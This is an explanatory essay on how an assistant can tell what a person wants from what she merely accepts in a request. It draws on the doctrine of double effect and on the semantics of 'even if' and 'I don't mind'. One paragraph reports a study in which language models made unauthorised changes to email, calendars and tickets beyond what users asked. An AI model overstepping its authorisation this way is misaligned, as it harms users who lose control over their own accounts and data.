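# Telling what a person wants from what they merely accept: request wording and clarifying questions

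## Ends, means and accepted costs in a request

People who hand over a task rarely list everything that will follow from it. Some results are the purpose of the task, some are steps towards it, and some are by-products that the person dislikes, doesn't mind or has never considered. Whoever does the work has to tell these apart, usually from a sentence or two. Moral philosophers have argued about the underlying distinction since Thomas Aquinas wrote on killing in self-defence in the thirteenth century, and computer scientists were discussing it by 1990. It has become a practical matter since programs built on language models (systems trained on large amounts of text that can follow written instructions and operate other software) began to carry out tasks for people and change things in the process.

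The person who makes a request is its principal. Whoever carries it out on her behalf, human or program, is the assistant.

### Five attitudes to one outage

A manager sends an assistant this message one evening: "Get the nightly report finished by six, even if the dashboard goes down for an hour." The report is a set of figures that must be ready before the working day, and the dashboard is a web page where staff watch the same figures live. She has allowed the dashboard to go down without saying how she feels about it, and managers with at least four different attitudes to the outage could have written the same sentence.

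One manager wants the outage. She suspects that nobody looks at the dashboard any more, and an hour without it will show whether anyone complains. Her wording is odd for that purpose, but she may not want to announce the test. A second manager needs the outage as a step towards the report, which cannot start until somebody switches off the dashboard and unlocks the database. A third, whose staff all arrive at nine, may have no preference. A fourth has a night shift that relies on the dashboard. She will hate to lose it, but a regulator expects the report at six and she has decided that the report matters more.

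A fifth manager could send the same request without the clause about the dashboard. Perhaps an ambulance service reads her dashboard, and she would rather have no report than lose the dashboard for an hour.

An end is an outcome the principal wants for its own sake within the request. The report is an end, even if she in turn wants it for the regulator. A means is an outcome she wants only because it helps bring about an end. A side effect is a consequence that is neither an end nor a means. If she would rather avoid a side effect but accepts it for the sake of the task, it is a tolerated cost. If she has no preference between the task with it and the task without it, she is indifferent to it. If she does not accept it even for the sake of the task, it rules the task out.

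Most of this shows in how the principal ranks four possible mornings. The numbers below are illustrative, and only their order within a row matters. The report is worth 10, a morning with neither report nor outage is worth 0, and the value of a morning with both is assumed to be the sum of their separate values.

| How the principal regards the outage | Report, no outage | Report and outage | Neither | Outage, no report |
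|---|---|---|---|---|
| As an end | 10 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| As a means, disliked in itself | 10 | 7 | 0 | −3 |
| With indifference | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| As a tolerated cost | 10 | 7 | 0 | −3 |
| As ruling the task out | 10 | −5 | 0 | −15 |

A manager who tolerates the outage ranks the report without it first, the report with it second, and no report last. A manager who wants the outage swaps the first two, and an indifferent one ties them. The manager with the ambulance service also ranks the report without an outage first, but prefers no report to a report with one. She differs from the tolerating manager only in degree, and the same person can hold either ranking depending on how long the outage lasts. Suppose an hour's outage is a loss of 3 to the night-shift manager, and the loss grows in proportion to the length. Four hours would be a loss of 12, which is more than the report is worth to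 her, so she would call the job off. Her request mentioned only one hour, so it doesn't show whether she would accept four.

Two rows of the table are identical, though, and more ranking will not distinguish them. A manager who dislikes the outage but needs it as a step ranks the four mornings the same way as a manager who tolerates it as a by-product. (The row for a manager who needs the outage but does not mind it in itself matches the indifferent one instead.) To tell a means from a side effect, one has to look at how the plan works.

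### Where the outage sits in the plan

Hills (2007), in *Intentions, Foreseen Consequences and the Doctrine of Double Effect*, distinguishes intended effects from merely foreseen ones by asking which effects a person chose her plan to achieve. A shopper drives out to get food, which is her end. She expects the trip to wear down her tyres, but she did not choose it for that purpose, so the wear is merely foreseen.

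Bratman (1987), in a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, describes the standard pair of cases in the literature. Terror Bomber bombs a school so that the children's deaths will terrorise the enemy population. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing that the blast will also destroy the school next door. Both expect children to die, but the deaths serve a purpose only in Terror Bomber's plan. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, gives the usual criterion that a component of a plan is a means if it is causally effective in securing the end or an earlier stage that leads to it.

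The criterion distinguishes two ways the dashboard could go down. In the first, somebody switches it off, which frees the database and lets the report finish. Without the outage, there would be no report. In the second, the report job runs at full speed and takes so much of the server's capacity that the dashboard stops responding. The outage and the report are then separate effects of the job, so the report would still arrive if the dashboard stayed up. Primoratz's *Terrorism and 'Collateral Damage'* quotes a phrase from the philosopher Joseph Boyle that describes the second case: a side effect is a condition "in spite of which" a person acts.

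The bombers come from a long debate over the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that, under this doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good, even though she may not cause that harm as a means to the same good. Bennett, in *Morality and Consequences*, and Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, both deny that the distinction matters so much morally. Neither denies that the distinction exists, and an assistant only needs it to exist.

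"Wanted" and "accepted" are safer words than "intended", which can cover both. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) counts the necessary steps towards an intended result as intended too, which seems right, but it also notes that the law extends the word to side effects that were extremely likely ("oblique" intent). By that standard, the manager with the night shift intends her outage as much as the experimenter does. Ordinary speakers stretch the word further when they disapprove of the result.

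### The counterfactual test

One way to find out which role a consequence plays is the counterfactual test, which is to ask whether the principal would still want the task, or would miss anything, if the consequence did not occur. In Bennett's version, he asks his bombers whether they would have been less likely to go through with the raid if they had believed that no civilians would die. He then notes that the answer depends on what else changes in the imagined situation.

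Suppose we ask two managers, one who needs the dashboard off and one who merely expects the job to crowd it out, whether they would still order the job if they believed the dashboard would stay up. If none of their other beliefs change, both still expect the report to be ready, so both say yes. If every belief they causally connect with the outage changes, both say no because neither expects a report. For the first, a live dashboard means a locked database, and for the second, it means the job never got up to speed. Bennett's solution is to change the beliefs about what the outage would have led to and keep those about what would have led to the outage. The manager who needs the outage then no longer expects her report and says no, while the manager who merely expects the outage still expects her report and says yes.

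The narrow version, in which the report stays fixed, cannot detect a means, but it is the right one for detecting ends and costs. If only the outage is removed, the experimenter loses something, the indifferent manager loses nothing, and the manager with the night shift is relieved. No version separates the manager with the night shift from the manager with the ambulance service, since both like the morning without the outage best, so somebody has to ask them about the morning with the outage.

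*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) runs the test in the opposite direction and makes it formal. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would leave the garage alone if he were guaranteed the money, so he intends to collect it. He would still want to set the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car. The same reasoning applies to the managers. If a power cut is going to take the dashboard down at four anyway, the manager who needs the database no longer has a reason to have the dashboard switched off, while the manager with the night shift still wants her job run.

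People often act for several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Ward and colleagues handle this by looking for a set of outcomes that would make the alternative just as good, but only if none of them is missing. For the experimenter, that set contains both the report and the outage. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) gave an earlier definition that also relied on causal models, but Ward and colleagues object that it allows an agent to intend outcomes she does not believe she can influence.

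If a person says she would be glad of a consequence, that proves little about whether she wants it. Bennett points out that the tactical bomber will be glad to hear of civilian deaths, because they are evidence that his bombs hit the factory. Similarly, the manager with the night shift may be pleased to see her dashboard go dark at four, because that shows the job is running. A principal also doesn't necessarily want a consequence just because she would cancel the task without it. Markoč discusses a case of Frances Kamm's in which a host gives a party only because he expects his friends to help clean up afterwards, but he does not give the party in order to get their help. A manager might likewise order the job only because she trusts an engineer to restart the dashboard at five. The restart is a condition of her request, but she has no wish to see engineers restart dashboards.

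### When the consequence will not come away from the task

The test depends on being able to imagine the task without the consequence, which is sometimes impossible. Suppose the report job needs exclusive access to the database, so that no other program can read the data while it runs, and the dashboard does nothing except read those data. It is hard to say what it would mean for the job to run as it should with the dashboard still up, because the dashboard would have to read from a database that no other program can read.

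Whether the outage is a means or a side effect depends on how it is described, even though the manager's wishes are the same either way. If "the dashboard goes down" means that staff see a blank page, the outage is a side effect, because the page could instead show figures saved the evening before, and the manager would be delighted with that. If it means that the dashboard loses access to the data, the outage is a means, because she needs the job to have the database to itself, and the dashboard's loss of access is part of that.

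Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, after Philippa Foot's remark that some effects are "too close" to what a person intends to count as unintended. Bennett gives the extreme case of a terror bomber who needs his victims only to appear dead until the war ends. By the test, the bomber does not intend them to die, a result that Bennett calls absurd but can find no way to avoid. Delaney replies that this bomber produces the appearance of death by killing, which makes the killing a means. For harder cases Delaney relies on "felt closeness", which he concedes nobody has turned into a precise standard. *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* argues that people often intend whole causal processes, not just the result they need. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, accepts the narrow reading, on which a soldier who throws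 himself on a grenade intends to absorb the blast but does not intend his death, however certain it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no clear resolution.

This is less of a problem for an assistant than for a moralist. If the assistant has no way to keep the dashboard running during the job, it makes no difference to that hour whether the outage counts as a means or a side effect. Fine distinctions are useful when the assistant can bring about one effect without the other. Bennett describes a politician who breaks up a trade union so that it cannot call a strike in December. He is sure that the union will never recover, but he aims only at a month's collapse. That may sound like an excuse for the politician, but the same distinction is good guidance for an assistant. The manager needs the database to herself only until the report is written, so the dashboard should come back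 after that.

### What the assistant does differently

*Contrastive Intentions* takes three marks of intention from Bratman. A person who intends an outcome has to work out how to bring it about, rules out plans that conflict with it, and usually tries to achieve it. None of these is true of a side effect that the person merely foresees. An assistant that takes on the manager's task also takes on these demands, so it matters which outcomes the manager intends and which the manager merely foresees.

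If the outage is an end, the assistant has to make it happen. If the report finishes at three with the dashboard still up, the assistant still has to take the dashboard down, because the experiment has not happened yet. If the outage is a means, the assistant has to bring it about only while the report depends on it. If the report still needs the outage at four and the dashboard is running, the assistant has to fix that. A spare copy of the database would make the outage unnecessary, though, and once the report is finished the assistant should stop and restore the dashboard.

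If the manager merely tolerates the outage, the assistant should look for a way to avoid it, such as running the job more slowly or using the spare copy. If there is none, it keeps the outage short, picks the quietest hour and warns the night shift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a similar addition to the doctrine of double effect, that people who cause harm as a side effect should try to minimise it and consider less harmful alternatives. It also endorses Michael Walzer's view that they must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to do so. The manager put the six o'clock deadline first, so the assistant can finish at ten to six instead of three, which makes almost no difference to her, but it shouldn't choose a workaround that misses the deadline. If she doesn't care whether there is an outage, looking for alternatives is wasted effort, and the assistant may take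 whichever route is easiest. If she would rather leave the job undone than have an outage, the assistant must find a way to do it without one, or leave it undone and tell her.

A disliked means and a tolerated cost lead to much the same conduct unless the outage fails to occur. In Bennett's example, if you survive the raid, the terror bomber has reason to drop another bomb on you, while the tactical bomber may rejoice to see you on your feet. Bennett did not think that this made one bomber morally worse than the other. In delegated work, however, the difference matters. If the outage doesn't happen, one manager needs her assistant to switch the dashboard off, while the other would be appalled if it did.

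Knowing what the principal permits does not show whether they want it or merely accept it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program compared every change a model made with the changes the user had authorised. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the model made unauthorised changes, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had asked only for a reply to a customer. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked before doing anything. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the runs that achieved the user's goal still included an unauthorised change. This comparison is a sensible way to catch overstepping, but the manager's "even if" clause would make the outage an authorised change. A model that switched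 off her dashboard for no reason would then pass, whether she wanted the outage or dreaded it.

### Evidence about what a principal wants

An assistant cannot see the manager's ranking or her beliefs about how the job works, so it has to infer them, mostly from her words.

An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it, which the hearer infers by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. For example, someone asks a colleague whether the report and the charts are ready, and she answers, "The report is." A cooperative speaker would have mentioned the charts if they were ready, so the hearer concludes that they aren't, even though she didn't say so.

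A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose that 60% of managers who dislike an outage would write at five in the morning to ask whether the dashboard is back, and that 5% of indifferent managers would. The likelihood ratio is then 12. If dislike and indifference were equally likely before the message, an assistant should now put the odds at 12 to 1 in favour of dislike. If indifference was four times as likely as dislike, it should put them at 3 to 1.

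## What "even if" and similar phrases say about a consequence

The manager mentions the outage only in the phrase "even if the dashboard goes down for an hour". Most readers would infer that she prefers a working dashboard, although she doesn't say so. They would infer this largely from the word "even". Without it, the request becomes "Get the nightly report finished by six if the dashboard goes down for an hour", which sounds like an instruction to wait for an outage before doing the report.

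### What "even" adds to a sentence

"Even" picks out one part of a sentence, which linguists call its focus. In *Even if*, the philosopher Bennett gives the example "Even the goats graze on the hillside in the afternoons", which marks the goats as remarkable, while "The goats graze on the hillside even in the afternoons" marks the time of day. Both sentences report the same fact, and Bennett holds that a sentence with "even" is true whenever the same sentence without it is true. The rest of the word's meaning determines when the sentence is "felicitous", or fitting to say.

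According to Bennett, "Even the children laughed at him" is appropriate only if it has a suitable "neighbour", a claim that replaces or drops the focus ("the children"), such as that the adults laughed at him. The speaker and hearer must both believe the neighbour and have it in mind. The neighbour and the claim about the children must naturally form parts of one more general truth, perhaps that the man looked ridiculous to everybody. It must also be more surprising that the children laughed than that the adults did.

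Surprise alone is too weak a requirement. The philosopher Stephen Barker imagined somebody who looks out of the window, expecting only family, and remarks that Pa and Grandma are in the yard and even Ronald Reagan. Reagan is the biggest surprise, but "even" sounds silly. Bennett replied that "even" would be fine after a party whose guests ranged from close family through cousins to former colleagues, if the host had met Reagan a few times. The guests would then lie on a scale of distance from the host, with Reagan far along it. So Bennett added that the focus must lie further along some scale than anything in the neighbour, and must be surprising because of its position on that scale. He also allowed "striking" or "noteworthy" in place of "surprising".

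Barker and William Lycan had independently proposed that "even" contains a hidden "every". On Lycan's account, "Even the priests reject papal infallibility" means that everybody in some group, including the priests, rejects it. Barker adds that the focus must be an extreme case. If they are right, the manager has given a broad permission, because she has ordered the report whatever happens within a range that includes an hour's outage. On Bennett's account, she needs to have only one milder case in mind, such as a night when the dashboard stays up.

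Bennett seems to have the better examples. "Otto was ecstatic. Even Ben quite liked it" is a natural report on a performance of Brahms, and it doesn't rely on any claim about everybody. In another example, a family is in a clothes shop, and someone who believes they all tried on a coat reports that even Granny did, when the younger girl was actually in the bathroom. Lycan's account implies that the report is false. Bennett finds that implausible, though he admits that such judgements rest on little more than intuition.

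What the scale measures is less clear. Many linguists think it measures likelihood, so "even" must introduce something less likely than the alternatives. Greenberg, in *Even, Comparative Likelihood and Gradability*, imagines a palace where any princess who gives birth may stay, and one who gives birth to a boy also becomes queen. A courtier can say that Princess Jane even had a boy, but not that she even had a girl, although the two are about equally likely. Greenberg concludes that the context supplies the scale, which in the palace is Jane's importance. The alternatives must also rank high enough on the scale. If a customer needs a strong tool, the seller can offer an iron one and add that another is even steel. If the first tool is plastic and the other is aluminium, "even" sounds wrong because both are too weak. For the manager's request, a natural scale is how much she will put up with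 to get her report.

### Two kinds of "even if"

John Pollock, the first philosopher to give "even if" much attention, treated it as an idiom in 1976 and held that anyone who asserts "Even if A, C" asserts C. This seems right when somebody says of an employer, "Even if he were to perform perfectly, she would fire him." The man will apparently lose his job whatever he does. David Lewis objected with the example of an employer who insists that her workers never drink, of whom somebody says, "Even if he were to drink just a little, she would fire him." This man can keep his job by staying sober. Pollock set the example aside as a non-standard use.

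Bennett thinks that both uses are standard and differ only in focus. In the sentence about the perfect performance, "even" focuses on the whole "if" clause, and the neighbour might be that she would fire him if he carried on as before. In the sentence about drink, "even" focuses on "just a little", and the neighbour is that she would fire him if he drank more. Bennett also came to deny that the man in the first sentence must lose his job. Suppose the employer has forbidden an actor to play Hamlet and would fire him for defying her. She would fire him even if he performed perfectly, but he may never go on stage, and so may keep his job.

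Gomes (2019), in *Concessive Conditionals Without Even if and Nonconcessive Conditionals with Even if*, separates the two uses by paraphrase. A concessive conditional makes sense when paraphrased with "whether or not", but not with "then as a consequence". The sentence about performing perfectly is concessive because she would fire him whether or not he performed perfectly. The sentence about drink is the opposite kind, which Gomes calls implicative, because if he drank just a little, then as a consequence she would fire him. Gomes accepts Pollock's claim only for concessives. He answers Bennett's counterexample by saying that the speaker asserts the concessive only on a supposition, which in the Hamlet story is that the actor defies her.

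The manager's request passes the test for a concessive because she wants the report by six whether or not the dashboard goes down, and an outage would be a strange reason to want it. But suppose she had written, "Run the report job even if the dashboard goes down for just ten minutes." The focus is now "just ten minutes", and the neighbour is that the assistant should run the job if the dashboard goes down for longer. A long outage is now a better reason to run the job than a short one, so this manager seems to want outages.

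Gomes describes a similar woman, Lucy, who is looking for an excuse to cancel a date and says, "Even if it rains, I'll cancel the date." Rain is the weakest excuse she would accept, and she would presumably be glad of it. An assistant that treated every "even if" as a sign of something unwelcome would misread both women.

### How "even if" comes to suggest a cost

On the usual reading of the original request, the manager dislikes the outage but accepts it. A reader can get there in six steps:

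1. She wants the report if the dashboard goes down for an hour.
2. She also wants it in some milder case, such as a night with no outage.
3. It is more surprising that she wants it with the outage than without.
4. The outage must therefore be a reason against running the job.
5. When something is a reason against a job that a person has ordered, it is usually because she would dislike it. So she dislikes the outage.
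6. She has ordered the job all the same, so she wants the report more than she wants to avoid the outage.

This makes the outage a tolerated cost.

The first three steps are close to the meaning of "even if". *A Compositional Semantics for 'Even If' Conditionals* (Vidal, 2016) builds something like them into the truth conditions. "Even if A, C" is true when C holds if A does, C also holds if A does not, and A is less favourable to C than its absence is. "Even if it's windy, Mary goes to the beach" is right if Mary sunbathes, since she goes in any case but would rather have no wind. If she were a professional kite surfer, a plain "if it's windy" would be right.

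Another of Vidal's examples shows how a stranger can infer a preference from the wording. Mary can't stand Cruella, who may turn up at a party, so she would naturally say, "Even if Cruella comes, I will go to this party." If she said "even if Cruella does not come", a listener who knew neither of them could conclude that she had hoped to meet Cruella. Similarly, if the manager had hoped for an outage, she could have written "even if the dashboard stays up". Crupi and Iacona (2022) point out in *On the Logical Form of Concessive Conditionals* that it would be weird to assert both versions. The manager's choice of one is therefore evidence of which outcome she prefers.

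Crupi and Iacona also observe that in a concessive the "if" clause does not support the main clause. If Glen will go out even if the weather is bad, then bad weather is no reason to think he will go out. So "even if the dashboard goes down" would be odd wording from the manager who needs the outage to unlock the database, because the outage helps the report along. She is more likely to write "even if you have to take the dashboard down". Taking the dashboard down helps the report, but having to take it down is bad news, since it means no gentler method works. "Even if it happens" therefore suggests a side effect, while "even if you have to do it" suggests a disliked means. People don't choose their words that carefully in an evening message, so an assistant should treat the difference as a hint.

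### Where the inference can go wrong

The fourth and fifth steps are the weak ones. Finishing the report during an outage might be surprising because the outage makes the report harder to finish. For example, the staff who check the figures might read them off the dashboard. The manager would then mean that they should not let an outage stop them, and she may not care about the dashboard otherwise. Zhu's *Even though as even if* describes a scale that would fit this reading. On Zhu's analysis, "Even though it's raining, John went out for a walk" presents a walk in the rain as less likely than a walk in dry weather, in the sense that there is less evidence for "if it's raining, he went" than for "if it's not raining, he went". Either John's dislike of rain or a flooded path would explain the difference.

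The outage might also have nothing to do with the job. Perhaps the company that hosts the dashboard has announced an hour of maintenance. In that case, the manager is telling her assistant to carry on during an outage and has not given permission to cause one. "Goes down" fits both situations because it leaves out who or what brings the dashboard down. *The Causal Structure of Utility Conditionals* (2013) addresses a similar problem with "if" sentences about things that people value. It argues that earlier accounts of what people infer from such sentences compared only how good or bad the two halves were. It adds the causal structure between the halves and tests this account in four experiments.

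Even if the outage is a reason against the job, it may not be the manager's own reason. Gomes notes that a concession goes against the hearer's expectations, or even the speaker's. A manager whose staff all arrive at nine may not care about the outage, but she may know that her assistant worries about outages and add the clause to reassure it. If both knew the outage was harmless, the clause would be strange. Similarly, Zhu notes that if the weather makes no difference to Mary's exercise, it is odd to say that although it didn't rain today, she didn't use the treadmill. The manager's clause is therefore good evidence that somebody might object to the outage, but weaker evidence that she does.

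Finally, she may be hiding what she wants. The manager who is testing whether anyone still looks at the dashboard can use "even if" to present the outage as a regrettable possibility. But a conscientious assistant will take her at her word and try to keep the dashboard up, which would ruin her test. She can rely on the phrase only when she thinks the outage is unavoidable or the assistant is careless. That makes hiding her aim this way less attractive, but how far an assistant can discount the possibility also depends on how common such managers are.

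There appears to be no corpus study of requests with an "even if" clause, and no experiment in which readers judge whether the writer of such a request dislikes the consequence. In the closest corpus work, *Imperatives in concessive clauses* (2008), Takahashi studies sentences built the other way round, with a command inside the concession. For example, a surf forecast recommends the northern ends of the beaches, "though don't expect much power". Takahashi found that "although", "though" and "except" readily introduce such commands, and that "even though" tends not to.

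Psychologists have tested "even if" in statements. Vidal cites Santamaría and colleagues (2005), who found that people read "not A and C" faster after "even if A, C" than after "if A, C". Moreno-Ríos and colleagues (2008) gave people a conditional and told them that its "if" clause was false. With a plain "if", most concluded that the main clause was false too, and with "even if" most rejected that conclusion. Both results support the second step, that the main clause also holds in the milder case, but they don't show that readers infer a dislike. *A theory of utility conditionals* is more relevant to that inference. It proposes that when people reason from conditionals, they use beliefs about how others make decisions, and so reach conclusions that don't follow logically. But it concerns "if p, then q" sentences in general, so the step from "even if" to a dislike still rests mostly on the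 examples and intuitions of linguists and philosophers.

### How far the permission reaches

Suppose the manager only tolerates the outage to get the report. Her request shows that the report is worth more to her than what she would lose from a 60-minute outage. If a shorter outage is never worse than a longer one, she would lose no more from a ten-minute outage, so she accepts that too.

MoCCA, a database of grammatical concepts, defines the *scalar concessive conditional strategy (str)* partly by the implication that the outcome under the most extreme condition also holds under less extreme ones. Bennett sees no need for such a rule. Erratic examiners, for example, might award prizes so far down the class that even Smith wins one, while passing over some better students. The manager's case doesn't depend on who is right, because if she accepts a long outage, she would also accept a milder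 one. This inference fails to cover a shorter outage only when it isn't milder. Ten minutes during the change of shift may hurt the night staff more than an hour at three in the morning, and six outages of ten minutes may be worse than one of an hour.

The same reasoning doesn't show whether she would accept two hours, because V can be greater than L(60) without being greater than L(120). With the earlier illustrative figures, the report is worth 10 and she loses 3 an hour, so she would accept two hours. If she lost 6 an hour, she would accept one hour but not two, and she could still send the same message.

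"Even" does not make the hour a maximum. Bennett points out that we can say even Smith won a prize when a worse student won one too. There is an implicature, however, because a cooperative manager who would accept two hours, and thought the job might take that long, would probably have said so. The hour may be her limit or only an engineer's estimate, but either way she has not agreed to two. She could refuse two hours without contradicting herself, just as, in Vidal's example, a match will go ahead even if it snows, but not if it snows and the ground freezes. If an assistant sees after fifty minutes that the job needs another hour, it can no longer rely on her message as permission to finish.

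Data loss is a different kind of harm from an outage, so it does not lie on the scale of minutes. Vidal discusses Lycan's example of a man who will stay polite if you insult him but not if you insult his wife. Nobody would accuse him of going back on his word. Likewise, if the report job takes the dashboard down for an hour and also deletes last week's figures, the manager has agreed only to the outage. She would obviously accept some trivial losses, such as a saved colour scheme, but the assistant would infer that from what it knows about dashboards, not from her clause about an hour.

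The clause also doesn't cover an outage that the assistant could easily avoid. The manager wants the same report whether or not the dashboard goes down, so if a slower run would keep the dashboard up and still meet the deadline, an outage gains her nothing. If avoiding the outage has a downside, it matters what she would gain by allowing it. She has accepted losing the dashboard for an hour to get the report by six, not to save the assistant some effort, and it is doubtful that she would accept it to save a little money on computing.

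### Other ways to mention the outage

English has many other phrases for attaching a consequence to a request. The table shows which attitudes each phrase fits if the manager writes sincerely and chooses her words with some care.

| Wording | Fits | Excludes |
|---|---|---|
| "even if the dashboard goes down for an hour" | Tolerated cost; indifference, if the assistant might object | End; ruling the task out |
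| "whether or not the dashboard goes down" | Indifference; tolerated cost | End; means; ruling the task out |
| "and take the dashboard down if necessary" | Means, usually a disliked one | End; ruling the task out |
| "at the cost of an hour's outage" | Tolerated cost; disliked means | End; indifference; ruling the task out |
| "even though the dashboard will go down" | Tolerated cost; indifference, if the assistant might object | End; ruling the task out |
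| "as long as the dashboard stays up" | Ruling the task out | Every other attitude |
| "Take the dashboard down so that (or in order to) …" | Means, disliked or not | Tolerated cost; ruling the task out |

"Whether or not" is more neutral than "even if". Gomes remarks that if he'll go whether or not she goes, we can't tell whether her going is favourable to his going, unfavourable or neither. It is therefore the better phrase for a manager who has no preference, though saying outright that she doesn't mind is better still.

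"If necessary" makes clear, as "even if" does not, that the assistant may cause the outage itself, but only when the report can't be ready by six otherwise. An experimenter who wrote this would lose her experiment whenever another method worked, and a manager indifferent to the outage would have no reason to add the restriction.

"At the cost of" describes the outage as a loss, so a manager who uses the phrase neither wants the outage nor is indifferent to it. The phrase doesn't show whether the outage is a means or a side effect. Somebody can get home at the cost of a taxi fare, which is a means of getting there, or at the cost of wet shoes, which are a side effect.

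A manager who writes "even though the dashboard will go down for an hour" believes that the outage will happen, whereas "even if" would leave that open. Zhu argues that "though" works like "if" but also presupposes that its clause is true. If the assistant knows how to prevent the outage, the manager is mistaken about her options, and the assistant should use the better method or tell her about it. The difference between the two phrases can disappear in translation, because French *même si* and Italian *anche se* can mean either.

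"As long as" makes the whole request conditional on avoiding the outage. The manager whose dashboard serves the ambulances might write "Get the report finished by six, as long as the dashboard stays up." She hasn't said what to do if it goes down, but ordinary listeners fill that in, as they do with a plain "if". In an example from *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a speaker offers a listener money if he mows the lawn. Logically, he could also earn the money by cooking dinner, but people usually take the offer to mean "if and only if". So if the dashboard starts to fail, the assistant should stop the job. The phrase can also set a limit that "even if" does not. For example, "as long as the dashboard is down for no more than an hour" rules out a two-hour outage.

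"So that" and "in order to" show which outcome is the means and which is the purpose. In "Take the dashboard down in order to finish the report by six", the outage is the means and finishing the report is the purpose. "Run the report job in order to take the dashboard down" reverses these roles. Neither sentence shows whether the manager dislikes the outage in itself. "So that" can also introduce a mere result, which "in order to" cannot. "Run the job at full speed, so that the dashboard goes down for an hour" could be an instruction to cause an outage or a warning that there will be one. If the job finishes with the dashboard still up, the first reading calls for taking it down and the second for leaving it up.

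People can also make a concession without "even". Gomes lists "I'll climb that mountain if it kills me" and "I wouldn't marry you if you were the last man on earth". *Concessive conditionals beyond Europe* surveys how languages form "even if" sentences, and one of the forms it reports is identical to the ordinary conditional. Listeners then have to work out the meaning from the content. Dying is not a plausible reason to climb a mountain, so they understand the climber's "if" as "even if". But an hour's outage is a plausible time to run a report, so removing "even" changed the meaning of the manager's request.

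She could safely drop "even" if she were exaggerating, as in "Get that report finished by six if it kills the dashboard." The assistant would learn that the report is urgent. But just as the climber isn't planning to die, she wouldn't be giving the assistant permission to destroy the dashboard.

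## What "I don't mind" and "I don't care" say

A manager who has no preference about the outage can tell her assistant so: "Get the nightly report finished by six. I don't mind if the dashboard goes down for an hour." Taken literally, "I don't mind" means that the outage doesn't bother her, which "even if" left open. But people also say they don't mind when they do mind, haven't made up their minds, or are being polite.

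### Four managers who don't mind

The indifferent manager, whose staff all arrive at nine, means it literally.

The manager with the night shift accepts the outage reluctantly, and by "I don't mind" she means only that she won't object. The phrase can mean this because "mind" covers both being bothered and objecting. Someone who asks "Do you mind if I sit here?" mainly wants permission, and "I don't mind" grants it without revealing much about how the person answering feels.

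A manager may also be undecided, either because she has never thought about who uses the dashboard at night or because she knows and can't weigh their trouble against the report. She can look indifferent, but a small saving distinguishes the two cases. Suppose the run with the outage costs a dollar less in computing. An indifferent manager takes the cheaper run, since a dollar is enough to break a tie. An undecided manager still can't choose, because the dollar doesn't help her work out what an hour of the dashboard is worth.

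The last manager dislikes the outage but doesn't say so. Perhaps her assistant is a colleague who has already stayed late, and she doesn't want to make his evening longer. Her dislike may be slight, or so strong that she would rather do without the report.

The indifferent manager and the reluctant manager each have a settled ranking of the possible mornings. The undecided manager hasn't ranked all of them, and the polite manager has a ranking but misreports it.

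### What the wording leaves open

Unlike "even if", "I don't mind if" doesn't present the outage as a reason against the job. People can also use it for something they want, as when a guest who is offered a beer answers "I don't mind if I do". The manager who is secretly testing whether anybody still looks at the dashboard can therefore truthfully write that she doesn't mind the outage, even though she wants it. The phrase doesn't rule this out, but most people who want something say so when they give instructions, so an assistant can normally assume that the outage isn't wanted.

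A manager who says "even if" accepts an outage for the sake of the report, while one who says "I don't mind" is commenting only on the outage. Suppose the report finishes at three with the dashboard still up, and the assistant wants to use the quiet hours to update the dashboard's software, which would take it offline for an hour. An indifferent manager loses nothing, but one with a night shift loses the dashboard and gets nothing she asked for in return. Both managers could have sent the same message, so the assistant should leave the update for another night or ask.

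"I don't care" comes in two versions that are easy to confuse. A manager who writes "I don't care whether the dashboard is up or down" names both outcomes and denies that she favours either. One who writes "I don't care if it takes the dashboard down, I need that report" is using the phrase much like "even if". She picks out something that people would expect her to care about and dismisses it because the report is urgent. She may well care at seven, when the report is in and the night shift complains. (The phrase can also count against the speaker, as it does for a company chairman in a well-known experiment who says that he doesn't care about the environment.)

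Unlike "goes down", "Feel free to take the dashboard down" makes clear that the assistant may cause the outage. It also treats the outage as something the assistant might like, and leaves the choice to the assistant. It is a poor phrase for a manager who wants the outage or believes that the report depends on it, because an assistant who saw no need to take the dashboard down would leave it up. The phrase also doesn't show whether the manager would be sorry to lose the dashboard.

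"I have no preference" comes closest to the definition of indifference, particularly when the speaker names the options: "I have no preference between a run at three with an outage and a run at five without one." A manager who only tolerates the outage might loosely say "I don't mind", but it would be untrue for her to write this sentence.

It also matters whether anybody asked, because a reluctant or undecided manager is more likely to say "I don't mind" in answer to a question than to volunteer it. A manager who volunteers it has thought of the outage herself and decided to mention it. If she disliked the outage, she had other phrases available, such as "even if". But if the assistant asks, "Do you mind if the dashboard goes down for an hour?", the question may be the first she has heard of an outage. "I don't mind" is the quickest and most agreeable answer, while "Yes, I do" calls for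 an explanation.

### Orders that express no wish

The assistant might also ask, "Can I take the dashboard down?", and get the answer "Sure, take it down." The answer is phrased as an order, but the manager may not want an outage. Linguists disagree about how such sentences work. *Endorsement of inconsistent imperatives*, by Condoravdi, Jarvis and Jeong, describes the dispute as one about endorsement, the inference that a person who uses an imperative (such as "Go left!") wants the thing done. Some linguists build endorsement into the meaning of the imperative, while others give the imperative a weaker meaning and say that endorsement comes from something else.

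The directions "Go right! … Since you like the scenic route, go left!" make sense only if the speaker has changed her mind. We would expect this if each imperative expresses a wish, because she can't coherently want both. But "Go right! Go left! I don't care" makes sense too, and listeners don't take her to have changed her mind.

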